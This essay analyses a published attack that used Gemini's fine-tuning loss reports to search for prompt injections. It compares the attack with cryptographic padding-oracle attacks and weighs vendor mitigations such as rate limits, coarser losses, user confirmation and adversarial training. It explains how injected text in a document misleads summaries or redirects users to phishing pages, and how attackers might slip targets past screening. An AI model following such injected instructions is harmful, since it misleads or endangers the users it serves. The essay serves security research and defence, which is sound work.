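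All the attacks together cost less than $10. Google did not charge for fine-tuning through the Gemini API in November 2024, so the researchers paid only for the replies they scored. These cost 18 cents per example on 1.0 Pro and 2 cents on 1.5 Flash.

On 1.0 Pro, most of the improvement came in the first third of the search, or about five hours, so an attacker could have stopped early. On 1.5 Flash, the success rate rose more slowly, over about three quarters of the search.

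### Where the attack worked badly

The attack's success rate varied widely between kinds of injection. In the phishing examples, the injected instruction is meant to send the user to a fraudulent password-reset page. The attack succeeded in only about 10 per cent of these on 1.5 Flash and 20 per cent on 1.0 Pro. Labunets and colleagues suspect that Google had trained the models to resist phishing.

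The attack was also weak in code analysis, where it used a comment in a short Python program to try to mislead the model about the program's output. It succeeded in 80 per cent of these examples on 1.0 Pro but only 40 per cent on 1.5 Flash. The researchers attribute the difference to the newer model being better at understanding code, though they could not tell whether Gemini also ran the program. In every other category, the success rate was above 60 per cent on both models.

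The attack did best where the harm depends on context, such as a wrong summary of a document. A model cannot easily recognise this as harmful, because the same reply might be what the user wants in another conversation. Phishing is harmful in almost any context, which makes it easier to train against. The overall success rate therefore depends a good deal on how many examples of each kind a benchmark contains.

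The study did not test jailbreaks. The researchers note that their method can obtain a loss for any prompt and any target, so it might also help an attacker who wants forbidden content. But developers train models extensively to refuse such requests, and the poor results on phishing suggest that this kind of training can make attacks much less successful. The figures of 65 and 82 per cent therefore do not indicate how well a jailbreak would work.

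### Other Gemini models

An attacker may not be able to fine-tune the model that a victim uses. Labunets and colleagues therefore took the texts that they had found on one model and tried them on others. These are the success rates at the default temperature:

| Searched on | Tested on | Unmodified | Random numbers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Flash | 29.5% | 45.0% | 56.0% |
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Pro | 33.5% | 53.0% | 63.5% |
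| 1.0 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 45.5% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.0 Pro | 39.5% | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 31.5% | 55.5% | 60.5% |
| 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 48.0% | 85.5% | 89.0% |

The researchers conclude that their attacks transfer well, and the last column supports this, but the random version also transfers well. Using the loss adds between 0.5 and 11 points in these tests, compared with about 21 points on the model that supplied it, so much of its benefit seems to have been specific to that model.

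On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the newest model in the study, nearly nine in ten attacks succeeded, more than on either of the models the researchers had searched on. But the random version did about as well, so the high success rate is almost no evidence that the leaked loss was useful. With texts from 1.0 Pro and the temperature at zero, both versions scored 90.0 per cent. Labunets and colleagues suggest that 2.0 Flash may simply have been better at following instructions, including injected ones.

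Random texts from the search on 1.5 Flash succeeded 71.5 per cent of the time on 1.0 Pro, while random texts from the search on 1.0 Pro itself succeeded only 61.3 per cent of the time in the main test. This is hard to explain, since one would expect the second group, which the researchers had chosen for its success on 1.0 Pro, to do better there. The researchers scored the transfer tests on five repetitions instead of twenty, which makes those results less precise. The discrepancy is a reason not to read much into differences of a few points in the table.

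### Google's own tests

Google had reported a much lower risk. According to Labunets and colleagues, its report on Gemini 1.5 described an attack that used internal access to the model and 15 million queries to try to make it disclose sensitive information. The attack used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the most successful candidates, and succeeded between 0 and 9 per cent of the time.

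Labunets and colleagues present their own 65.3 per cent as evidence that such attacks remain a danger. The two results are compatible because Google was looking for universal strings, which have to work in many different conversations, while Labunets and colleagues ran a new search for every example. Each search took into account the model's general instructions, the user's question and the surrounding document, and the resulting text only had to work in that one conversation.

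A universal string is harder to find but more useful to an attacker, who can post it on a web page and wait for people to ask about the page in their own words. The attacker in the other study has to know or guess the conversation beforehand. This is sometimes realistic, since many people will ask an assistant to summarise their latest email in much the same way. But the researchers did not measure how well their texts work when the user's question changes.

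The aims also differed. Disclosing private information is a more serious breach than giving a wrong summary, and a model may have had more training against it. The difference in effort was smaller than the figures of 15 million queries and 90 requests suggest, because the forty searches on each model together used several million loss values.

A later Google DeepMind report, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), indicates that universality alone does not explain Google's low figure. The attacks in this report also had to work across many conversations. Each step of an attack used a score calculated over a batch of examples, and the researchers then measured success on 500 test examples for each scenario. Against a version of Gemini 2.0 without special defences, an attacker could produce a highly successful string for less than $10. The model and the search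 method both differed from those in the Gemini 1.5 report, so either may have contributed to the change.

One of these attacks, TAP, has a second language model write and refine the injections. It succeeded about as often as the other methods Google tried and usually needed fewer queries. TAP is a blackbox attack that doesn't require access to any scores, so closing the leak in the fine-tuning service would have removed one way of finding injections but left the most convenient one available.

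### Repeating the study

The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy were mainly concerned that Labunets and colleagues had demonstrated the attack on only one service, so nobody knew which other services were vulnerable. The researchers agreed in their response and encouraged others to investigate.

Nobody seems to have published such a study or a replication on newer models since. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes only the original experiments. It calls the fine-tuning interface a "loss-feedback oracle", a term close to the language of cryptography, but does not compare the interface with padding oracles. Its summary of the study mentions the high success rates and the transfer between models, but leaves out the random version that did nearly as well in some of those tests.

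Researchers can no longer repeat the original study exactly. Google ended support for Gemini 1.0 Pro in the Gemini API in February 2025 and shut down the tested version of 1.5 Flash in May 2025. The 1.5 Flash version was the last model that customers could fine-tune through this service. Google had already restricted the service's settings in April in response to the original researchers' report. It shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash in June 2026 and was offering Gemini 4 by October.

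Vertex AI, which had supplied the log-probabilities for comparison, retired the same versions of 1.0 Pro and 1.5 Flash in April and May 2025, according to Google's list of discontinued models. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* says customers could still fine-tune other models on Vertex AI. A new study would first have to establish what the loss there measures, because the formula with K(X) describes only the service that Labunets and colleagues examined.

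## Does the logic of a padding-oracle search carry over to prompts?

Before sending a single query, Vaudenay could calculate what his attack would cost and be sure that it would end with the plaintext. Labunets and colleagues had no such calculation for Gemini. They had to run the search and then count how many of their injections worked. The difference comes down to six conditions, which a padding-oracle search meets and a search guided by loss meets only in part:

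| Condition | Padding-oracle search | Search guided by a training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable answers | Yes, apart from random noise | Yes, but an unknown error repeats too |
| Adaptive queries | Yes | Yes |
| Separable parts | Yes, one byte at a time | Not in general |
| A unique target | One plaintext, which already exists | Many texts may work, or none |
| A way to confirm success | The same oracle confirms it | The attacker has to test the model's replies |
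| A guarantee of finishing | At most 256 tries per byte, plus a few checks | None |

Adaptive querying, in which earlier results determine later queries, carries over best. In a padding-oracle attack, the attacker can send all 256 guesses for one byte together if the server tolerates it, and only has to wait for the result before guessing the next byte. An AES block has sixteen bytes, so it takes about sixteen rounds of queries. The search on Gemini also worked in rounds, since each fine-tuning request returned the losses of many candidates, and the researchers used these to choose the next ones.

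### Control without prediction

A padding-oracle attacker relies on malleability because they have no key with which to encrypt text of their choice. A customer of a fine-tuning service does not need it, because the service accepts any prompt and any target text. But malleability also makes the effect of each change to the ciphertext predictable, whereas the effect of a new prompt on the loss is unknown until the service reports it.

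A padding-oracle attacker calculates part of the next query from earlier answers, whereas a prompt attacker uses earlier answers to find which candidate did best and starts the next round of guesses from there.

### Two slots

Suppose that a prompt has two slots, each of which can hold A or B, and that the losses are as follows:

| | Second slot A | Second slot B |
|---|---|---|
| First slot A | 5 | 6 |
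| First slot B | 6 | 1 |

A search starts at AA, where the loss is 5, changes one slot at a time and accepts only improvements. It tries AB and BA, but rejects both because each raises the loss to 6. No other single change is possible, so the search stops at AA without trying BB, which has a loss of 1.

Now suppose that each slot contributes to the loss independently. In the first slot, A adds 3 and B adds 1. In the second, A adds 2 and B adds nothing:

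| | Second slot A | Second slot B |
|---|---|---|
| First slot A | 5 | 3 |
| First slot B | 3 | 1 |

AA and BB have the same losses as before, but the search can now get from AA to BB. Changing either slot to B lowers the loss to 3, and then changing the other lowers it to 1. The best choice for one slot doesn't depend on what the other contains, so the search can choose each slot separately, as the padding attacker does with bytes.

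A slot-by-slot search can work even if the slots are not fully independent. If the losses were 5 for AA, 4 for AB, 3 for BA and 1 for BB, the slots would interact, since changing the second slot to B would lower the loss by 1 when the first held A and by 2 when it held B. But the change would help in both cases, and the search would still reach BB. It gets stuck only when interactions cause a change that would otherwise lower the loss to raise it.

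Biologists call the pattern in the first table *reciprocal sign epistasis*. Two mutations are each harmful alone but beneficial together, so a population that acquires them one at a time can get stuck with a worse combination. A peak is a combination that no single change improves. Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova proved in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions* (2022) that in a landscape with several peaks, the number of these interactions is at least the number of peaks minus one. The first table has two peaks, AA and BB, and one such interaction, which is the minimum.

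It follows that a landscape without any traps has only one peak, and a search that accepts every improvement will find it. The converse is false, since a landscape can contain traps and still have only one peak if a change in some third position leads past them. (The theorem assumes that every single change makes at least a tiny difference.)

Ordinary language gives some reason to expect traps in prompts. Anyone who turns "New York" into "Los Angeles" one word at a time has to pass through "Los York" or "New Angeles". How much this matters probably varies with the task. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a system for improving prompts automatically, contains measurements of how smoothly accuracy changed from prompt to prompt on three ordinary tasks. In the fitted model, the correlation between the accuracies of two prompts is

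e^(−d/a)

where d is the distance between the prompts, calculated from numerical representations of their meaning, and a is a constant for each task. On one task a was 0.66, and on the other two it was between 0.17 and 0.18. At a distance of 0.2, the correlation would be 0.74 on the first task but only about 0.3 on the others. A good prompt on the first task therefore tended to have good neighbours, while on the other two a fairly small change in meaning could make a large difference.

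These measurements cover 58 to 96 prompts per task, all among the best the system had found, and they measure accuracy instead of loss. Nobody seems to have published similar measurements for the losses that Gemini's service reported. The search on Gemini made progress, so one-at-a-time changes must often have helped, but the results don't show how many searches stopped short of a much better text. The two-slot table shows only that this can happen even when the reported loss is perfectly accurate.

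### Errors that repeat

The JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement. Its average is generally assumed to be zero, which is why averaging response times worked for Canvel and colleagues. Averaging does not remove systematic error, or bias. Eurachem's *Using repeated measurements to improve the standard uncertainty*, a leaflet for analytical laboratories, warns that dividing the spread of results by the square root of their number is only sometimes right.

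Gemini's reported loss had hardly any random error. When Labunets and colleagues resubmitted the same examples, the service returned the same values to the last reported digit. The loss was therefore far less noisy than a server's response time. But repetition could not remove the prompt-dependent term K(X), because it was the same every time.

A bias does no harm to a comparison if it is the same on both sides. Let T₁ and T₂ be the true losses of two prompts on the same target. The difference between the reported losses is

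(T₁ − T₂) + (K(X₁) − K(X₂))

If K were the same for every prompt, the second bracket would be zero and the ranking would be correct, however large K was. But K(X) varies between prompts, and a large enough difference can put two prompts in the wrong order.

Padding oracles can also mislead an attacker repeatedly, as when the server accepts an accidental 02 02. The attacker can resolve the ambiguity with a different query because the padding rule lists every way a block can be correct, but Labunets and colleagues had no such list for K(X).

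### Knowing when the search has succeeded

The padding attacker looks for one particular plaintext, and the server's answers confirm each byte in turn. Labunets and colleagues define their task as finding the text that makes a chosen reply most probable when added to the rest of the conversation. If the text's length is limited, a best text always exists, but even that one may leave the reply very unlikely.

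However, the attacker doesn't need the best text. *Snare* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks, attributes them to "regions in the input space" where a model gives harmful replies a high probability. A region can contain many texts, and any of them will work. This may partly make up for the lack of separability. The search that used random numbers succeeded fairly often, which suggests that working texts were not especially rare on Gemini, though clearer wording and repeated tries also helped that search.

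A search that accepts only improvements must eventually stop, because it never returns to an earlier text and there are only so many texts of a given length. In the first two-slot table, it stops after two failed attempts without finding BB, and the answers don't show that a better combination exists. The padding attacker can't get stuck this way, because one of the 256 values for the next byte must be right.

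Even a low loss does not ensure the behaviour that the attacker wants. Suppose that the target has twenty tokens and that the model always writes the most probable token. The attacker compares two prompts:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first target token | 0.01 | 0.7 |
| Probability of each later target token | Almost 1 | 0.7 |
| Loss | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| What the model writes | Something else | The target, word for word |

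The first prompt has the lower loss because only one token of the target is improbable. But if another token has a probability of 0.9 at the start, the model picks that one and doesn't produce the target. Under the second prompt, each token of the target is more likely than all the alternatives combined, so the model writes the whole text despite the higher loss. If the model picked tokens more randomly, the contrast would be less stark, but the loss would still be an incomplete guide to what it writes.

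The opposite error is also possible, because the loss is calculated for one exact wording. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) describes a small test that gave several models a harmless request for a blog post about a software library. The researchers calculated each model's loss on the same cheerful opening, in which the model agrees to help. The losses differed widely. They were extremely high for several models with extra safety training, probably because that training taught them to avoid that kind of opening. Presumably these models would still have written the blog post, but with a different opening.

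For these reasons, Labunets and colleagues judged each text by the model's replies instead of its loss, and reported a success rate. A padding attacker does not need a success rate, because finishing a block reveals its plaintext.

### Recovering a secret or finding a text

The best argument for the analogy is that innocuous answers can defeat secrecy. A single padding error or training loss reveals almost nothing worth hiding. Yet Vaudenay calls the correctness of the padding a "hard core bit", meaning a bit that is as hard to compute as the hidden text it comes from. Training losses are also useful in large numbers, as a substitute for the log-probabilities that vendors had withheld.

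A padding-oracle attack also leaves the block cipher unbroken, and the attack on Gemini leaves the model's weights hidden and practically unchanged. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* therefore distinguishes the Gemini attack from attacks that corrupt a model with poisoned training examples. An engineer who knew the history of padding oracles would have had good reason to distrust the loss report before anyone tested it.

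One argument against the analogy is that the two attacks produce different things. A padding-oracle attack recovers a secret message, while the attack on Gemini produces a new text that works some of the time and recovers neither the weights nor anyone's data. If that text later makes an assistant forward private email, the attacker gets the email by using the text, not by reading the losses.

Secrecy also protects the two systems to very different degrees. An attacker who gets the key can decrypt the message at once, but one who gets a language model's weights still has to search for a hostile prompt, even though they can calculate every loss exactly, with no K(X) in the way. In *Position*, a critique of research on attacks against language models, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe automated searches for jailbreaks as extremely inefficient and close to random, even with full access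 to the model. They note that human experts often find the best attacks.

Fine-tuning can leak a secret in the stricter, cryptographic sense. *VeilTune* (2026) describes such a leak in protocols for training an *adapter*, a small set of weights added to a public model, on somebody else's data. The adapter is meant to stay private, but the protocols reveal some intermediate values during training, and an attacker in the data owner's position could use them to build a close copy. On three of the four tasks tested, the copies gave the same answers as the original on at least 93.9 per cent of the test inputs, against at most 92.2 per cent for a local model used for comparison. On the fourth and hardest task, the copies agreed with the original on 82.9 to 93.0 per cent of inputs, and the local model on at most 72.4 per cent.

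Values from a single training step were enough for this. Using values from the last 100 steps raised the agreement by at most 2.5 percentage points. The attack does not contradict the protocols' security proofs, which allow the protocols to reveal these values. Similarly, the proof for HCBC assumed an attacker without a padding oracle. The attack on these protocols resembles a padding-oracle attack more closely than the attack on Gemini does, because the attacker is copying a particular adapter and the copy can be more or less accurate.

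The analogy is therefore more convincing about the leak than about the search. It gives good reason to suspect that a loss report helps an attacker, but no way to calculate how much it helps or how many queries the attacker needs.

### Injections and jailbreaks

Cryptographers usually define security through a game that an attacker either wins or loses. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) set up such a game for AI systems in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. They prove theorems by assuming a rule that classifies every result as acceptable or not. But they concede that for general-purpose systems, no algorithm can define whether an answer is correct or useful. In their example, a user asks an assistant about the next meeting and gets the correct but useless reply that it is the one after the current meeting.

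Someone planning a prompt injection can often supply the missing rule for judging success, such as whether the assistant forwards the email. Rando and colleagues agree that the goal of an injection is often clear and that researchers can measure success directly. Injections therefore come fairly close to meeting the condition that the attacker can confirm success, although the confirmation comes from the model's behaviour rather than the loss.

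This is easiest when the whole attack takes place in one reply, as in the Gemini tests. An assistant that uses several tools in turn may go wrong at any step, and Rando and colleagues point out that researchers often cannot see the intermediate outputs, which makes an attack harder to refine. The loss for one target text would probably be a poorer guide in such cases, but this is an inference, since the Gemini study did not include them.

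Labunets and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, so the whole comparison is inference there. A search could start the same way, but it would be harder to tell when it had succeeded. As Rando and colleagues note, "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often search for a prompt that makes a compliant opening more probable, then have another model judge the full reply. Many of these judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even if its content is harmless. Non-experts also struggle to tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

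In a jailbreak, the attacker has the advantage of writing the whole prompt and does not have to guess what a victim will ask. But the attacker must also send the target text to the fine-tuning service. According to Labunets and colleagues, vendors already screen training examples for forbidden content, but such screening is not always possible for injections. An injection's target may be only a wrong sum or a misleading summary, which looks much like an ordinary training example, while an openly harmful target is easier to notice. Using only a compliant opening as the target is less conspicuous, but its loss is weak evidence of whether the model would go on to write anything dangerous.

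## What did vendors change, and would cryptography's repairs work?

Labunets and colleagues reported their attack to Google on 18 November 2024, and Google restricted the fine-tuning service in early April 2025. According to Android Authority's *Gemini hackers are using its own tools against it* (28 March 2025), Google did not respond directly to the technique, but a spokesperson called defence against this class of attack "an ongoing priority" and pointed to existing safeguards and regular internal testing.

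### Google's mitigation

Google wanted the restrictions to rule out training runs that barely change the model, because the loss from such a run describes the model everyone else uses. It also wanted to stop customers from matching a reported loss to a single example. In a statement that Labunets and colleagues quote, Google wrote that attackers "can no longer correlate the reported loss values to the individual inputs". An attacker running a search needs to know which candidate did best, so a loss that can't be matched to a particular candidate is much less useful.

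Labunets and colleagues object that such limits also hurt honest developers, who need control over the same settings. The recommended learning rate depends on dataset size, and low rates often make training more stable. They add that a fine-tuning service costs a vendor more to run than a service that only answers prompts, so any loss of usefulness could make it uneconomic. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* agrees that Google's restrictions made the service less usable, but neither work quantifies the harm.

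The harm to customers probably depends on where the vendor sets the limit. Customers pay for training because they want the model to change, so a limit that excludes only runs with practically no effect should do them little harm. The harm becomes significant when the limit also excludes small, careful adjustments. Many customers might never notice. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* advises them to leave the settings alone in their first job, because Google chose the defaults from its own benchmarks. Experienced developers with unusual data are the most likely to be affected.

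Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the mitigation. In May 2025, weeks after introducing the restrictions, Google shut down the last model that customers could tune through the Gemini API, so there was little time to test them.

### Who can still fine-tune

The Gemini API has had no tunable model since then. Google attributes this to the retirement of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and in November 2025 it still planned to bring tuning back. Google Cloud, the company's platform for businesses, continued to offer tuning, and by mid-2026 the examples in its documentation used Gemini 3.5 Flash.

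OpenAI is withdrawing fine-tuning in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access to the self-serve platform on 7 May 2026. On 2 July the company also excluded customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

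Neither company has described its withdrawal as a response to the attack. Google retired the same version of 1.5 Flash on Vertex AI in the same month, which is consistent with an ordinary retirement. OpenAI told developers in an email that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so fewer customers need fine-tuning (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). Laurie Voss, of the software company Arize, similarly said that a few specialised companies across the industry train models more than ever, while most developers work on the prompts, tools and tests around a model instead.

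If that is right, the trade-off between usefulness and security has shifted since Labunets and colleagues wrote about it. They treated fine-tuning as something developers could hardly do without, but a year later a leading vendor judged that most of its customers could do without it.

### The earlier restrictions on log-probabilities

Vendors had faced a similar choice over log-probabilities. Developers use them to measure a model's confidence in an answer, but they also gave attackers a score to guide their searches. Labunets and colleagues report that vendors whose interfaces had allowed such attacks began to return fewer log-probabilities or none. In 2026, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* still described this kind of access as increasingly restricted.

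These changes closed one interface, but attackers could still use the loss values from the fine-tuning service instead. Canvel and colleagues had similarly got past OpenSSL's identical error messages by timing the server's responses. In both cases, the repair blocked the leak where people had noticed it, but the system still computed the same quantity and revealed it elsewhere.

Programmers can try to make response times equal without honest users noticing, but customers would notice if a vendor removed every sign of progress from a training run, because they look for those signs.

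### Less detailed answers

A web server can answer every faulty message with the same generic error, because an honest sender only needs to know that the message failed. A customer training a model needs more information than that, but the vendor can still make the loss coarser by rounding it, reporting it less often, or combining several examples in one figure. Google's second restriction is a measure of this kind.

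Coarser loss values should hurt an attacker more than a customer, because the attacker looks for small differences between very similar texts, while the customer follows a large change over a whole run. Suppose a customer's loss falls from 60 to 20 during training. If the service rounds to the nearest 5, the customer can still see the fall clearly, but an attacker comparing two prompts with losses of 46.0 and 45.5 would see 45 for both.

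But this argument covers only a single comparison, and Adler's search for faces succeeded even with heavily rounded scores. A vendor would have to test how much a given amount of rounding slows a search for prompts, and no such test seems to exist.

The vendor could also encourage customers to judge the finished model rather than the training. Google Cloud, for example, offers to evaluate a tuned model's answers automatically after a job finishes. This measures what most customers ultimately care about, but it is less useful for finding out why a run went wrong halfway through.

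Withholding the loss removes a convenient signal, but a model that answers questions always gives some feedback about whether an attack has worked, even if the vendor reports no numbers. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* that a model's text answers alone could guide optimisation. Google DeepMind had already found that a text-only method worked about as well against Gemini as methods that used scores.

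### Limits on repeated queries

Limits had worked poorly against attacks of this kind, as the password attack on TLS and the delay in Tenex showed. Busy servers handle huge numbers of requests, many of them faulty, so a limit strict enough to stop the attack might also have locked out honest users.

Fine-tuning is better suited to limits because honest customers do it rarely. The attack on Gemini took 90 training requests for each injection, and the researchers did not hit a cap. If a vendor allowed five runs a week, 90 requests would take 18 weeks instead of 15 to 60 hours. On Gemini 1.0 Pro, where most of the improvement came in the first third of the search, an attacker could stop after about six weeks. Many injections would be out of date by then, since they depend on a particular model and conversation.

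A limit on requests doesn't limit the number of examples in each request. An attack on one injection used tens of thousands of loss values, so a vendor that wants to limit the leak has to cap the number of examples too. That cap can't be very low, because Google Cloud recommends at least 100 to 500 examples for an ordinary job, and some customers will want to upload many more.

Prices also limit attacks. If each run on the Gemini API had cost $5 instead of nothing, one injection would have cost $450, and forty injections $18,000 for each model. A customer who needed three runs to get a good model would have paid $15. Such a price would discourage someone trying to spread misleading summaries, but perhaps not someone hoping to steal valuable correspondence.

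Limits of either sort reduce an attack's success gradually. A padding attacker who loses access to the server halfway through a block has half its bytes and can't get the rest, while a prompt attacker keeps the best text found so far, which may already work.

A vendor could also look for suspicious patterns, as some designers of watermark detectors do. Labunets and colleagues describe their training jobs, and the effect of those jobs on the vendor, as indistinguishable from honest ones. That may well be true of a single job, but a long series of jobs that train a model on near-copies of the same example, and whose results nobody uses, seems easier to notice. It is an open question whether vendors could detect such a series reliably without bothering developers who are experimenting.

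### Why authentication has no direct counterpart

Authenticated encryption ended the padding attacks by shutting out anyone without the key, but the attacker on a fine-tuning service is a customer. Labunets and colleagues point out that most vendors let anyone sign up as a developer, and the attacker can then upload examples like everybody else. Even if a vendor made every customer sign each example with an unbreakable key, the attacker's signatures would be valid. They would prove who sent the examples and that nobody altered them in transit, but not why the customer wanted the losses.

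Public-key encryption also has no outsiders, since anyone can encrypt a message with a public key. OAEP's integrity check, properly implemented, still keeps attackers from learning anything by altering someone else's ciphertext. Attackers can encrypt their own messages, and the server will accept them, but they learn nothing new from its answer because they already know what those messages contain.

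The comparison with padding oracles fails here because even a fine-tuning customer who uploads an honest example learns the probability the model assigns to the target text. Refusing malformed requests wouldn't prevent this, since every proper answer contains some of that information and the customer is paying for it.

The nearest substitutes are identity checks and screening. Vendors that know who their customers are can ban an attacker and perhaps help the police, and their per-account limits are harder to avoid. Screening the training examples is less effective against injections, whose targets often look harmless. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports a related problem with a different attack, in which customers weakened a model's refusals with training data that contained nothing harmful.

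Screening also misses some attackers and flags some honest customers, while a good authentication code almost never makes either kind of mistake. Suppose that 10 of a vendor's 100,000 customers are attackers, and that a filter catches 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest customers. It will flag 9 attackers and about 1,000 honest customers, so more than 99 per cent of the people flagged will be honest. The vendor can send flagged customers to a human reviewer, but can't reject them all the way a server rejects every message that fails authentication.

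Authentication would fit more naturally at the other end of the attack, in the victim's assistant. The software around the model usually knows which text came from the user and which came from outside. Labunets and colleagues explain that it joins these parts into a single sequence of tokens, separated by special markers, even though their sources have different levels of trust. The markers show where each part begins, but the model can still follow an instruction in an untrusted part, whereas a server that checks an authentication code rejects any message that fails the check.

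### Removing the feature

TLS 1.3 dropped the vulnerable methods, and website owners lost little because authenticated encryption did the same job. A vendor that stops offering fine-tuning likewise removes the leak, whatever its reasons for stopping. How much customers lose depends on how good the alternatives are. OpenAI thinks that prompts are enough for most purposes. One developer complained in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum, that the decision "kind of hurts the main appeal" of its services. Customers who need fine-tuning can use a model with public weights, and Sawers notes that the usual methods for fine-tuning these models remain available.

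A vendor might also keep fine-tuning but stop reporting the loss. Customers would lose less than if the vendor removed fine-tuning altogether, but Labunets and colleagues think developers need the loss to train a model well.

The slow disappearance of SSL 3.0 suggests that removing a signal from one product may not be enough. The vendor also has to check every other product that gives access to the same model, including those run by partners.

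Closing the service also does nothing about hostile prompts that attackers have already found. These prompts keep working for as long as the model stays in use, and may work on its successors, as most of those found on Gemini 1.5 Flash did on 2.0 Flash. Only changes to the model or the software around it can help against them.

### Hardening the model

Black and Urtubia advised designers to remove CBC's malleability instead of trying to close every leak. The corresponding aim for a language model is to make it ignore injected instructions, so that there are fewer working injections for a better search to find.

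The main method is *adversarial training*. Developers attack their own model, collect the injections that succeed, and train the model to carry on with the user's task despite them. They then repeat the process on the new version. Google DeepMind's May 2025 report on defending Gemini describes continuous testing of this kind, in which the company runs a set of attacks against past, current and future models. The attacks adapt to the defences they encounter. Otherwise, a model might learn to recognise a fixed list of injections and remain open to slightly different ones.

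Labunets and colleagues had poor results with phishing, which Google may have trained its models to resist, and this is some indirect evidence that hardening helps. But their high success rates on Gemini 2.0 Flash showed that newer models aren't necessarily safer. Training a model to follow instructions conflicts with training it to ignore instructions from untrusted sources, unless it also learns whose instructions to follow.

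Adversarial training lowers the success rate of an attack without bringing it to zero, and attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for a single attempt and n the number of attempts:

| Chance for one attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
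|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A success rate of 1 per cent therefore offers little protection against somebody who can send a hundred emails. Anyone who publishes a figure for a model's resistance needs to state how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker could learn from the failures. A 128-bit authentication code, by contrast, gives a forger a chance of about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ per attempt, and the chance remains negligible even after a billion attempts.

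The same formula shows why hardening and query limits work well together. When p is small and hardening cuts it to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. A query limit that was too loose for the old model may be strict enough for the hardened one.

In a blog post about prompt injection, Google describes a strategy of *defence in depth*, which layers several protections so that an attack that gets past one may fail at the next. The layers include adversarial training, classifiers that look for hostile text, and requests for the user's confirmation. Confirmation comes closest to a cryptographic check, because ordinary software can enforce it regardless of the model's input. If an assistant needs approval before it forwards an email, an injection has to get past the user as well as the model. Confirmation does not protect against false summaries,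 which were among the attacks that worked best on Gemini, because the assistant takes no action that the user could refuse.
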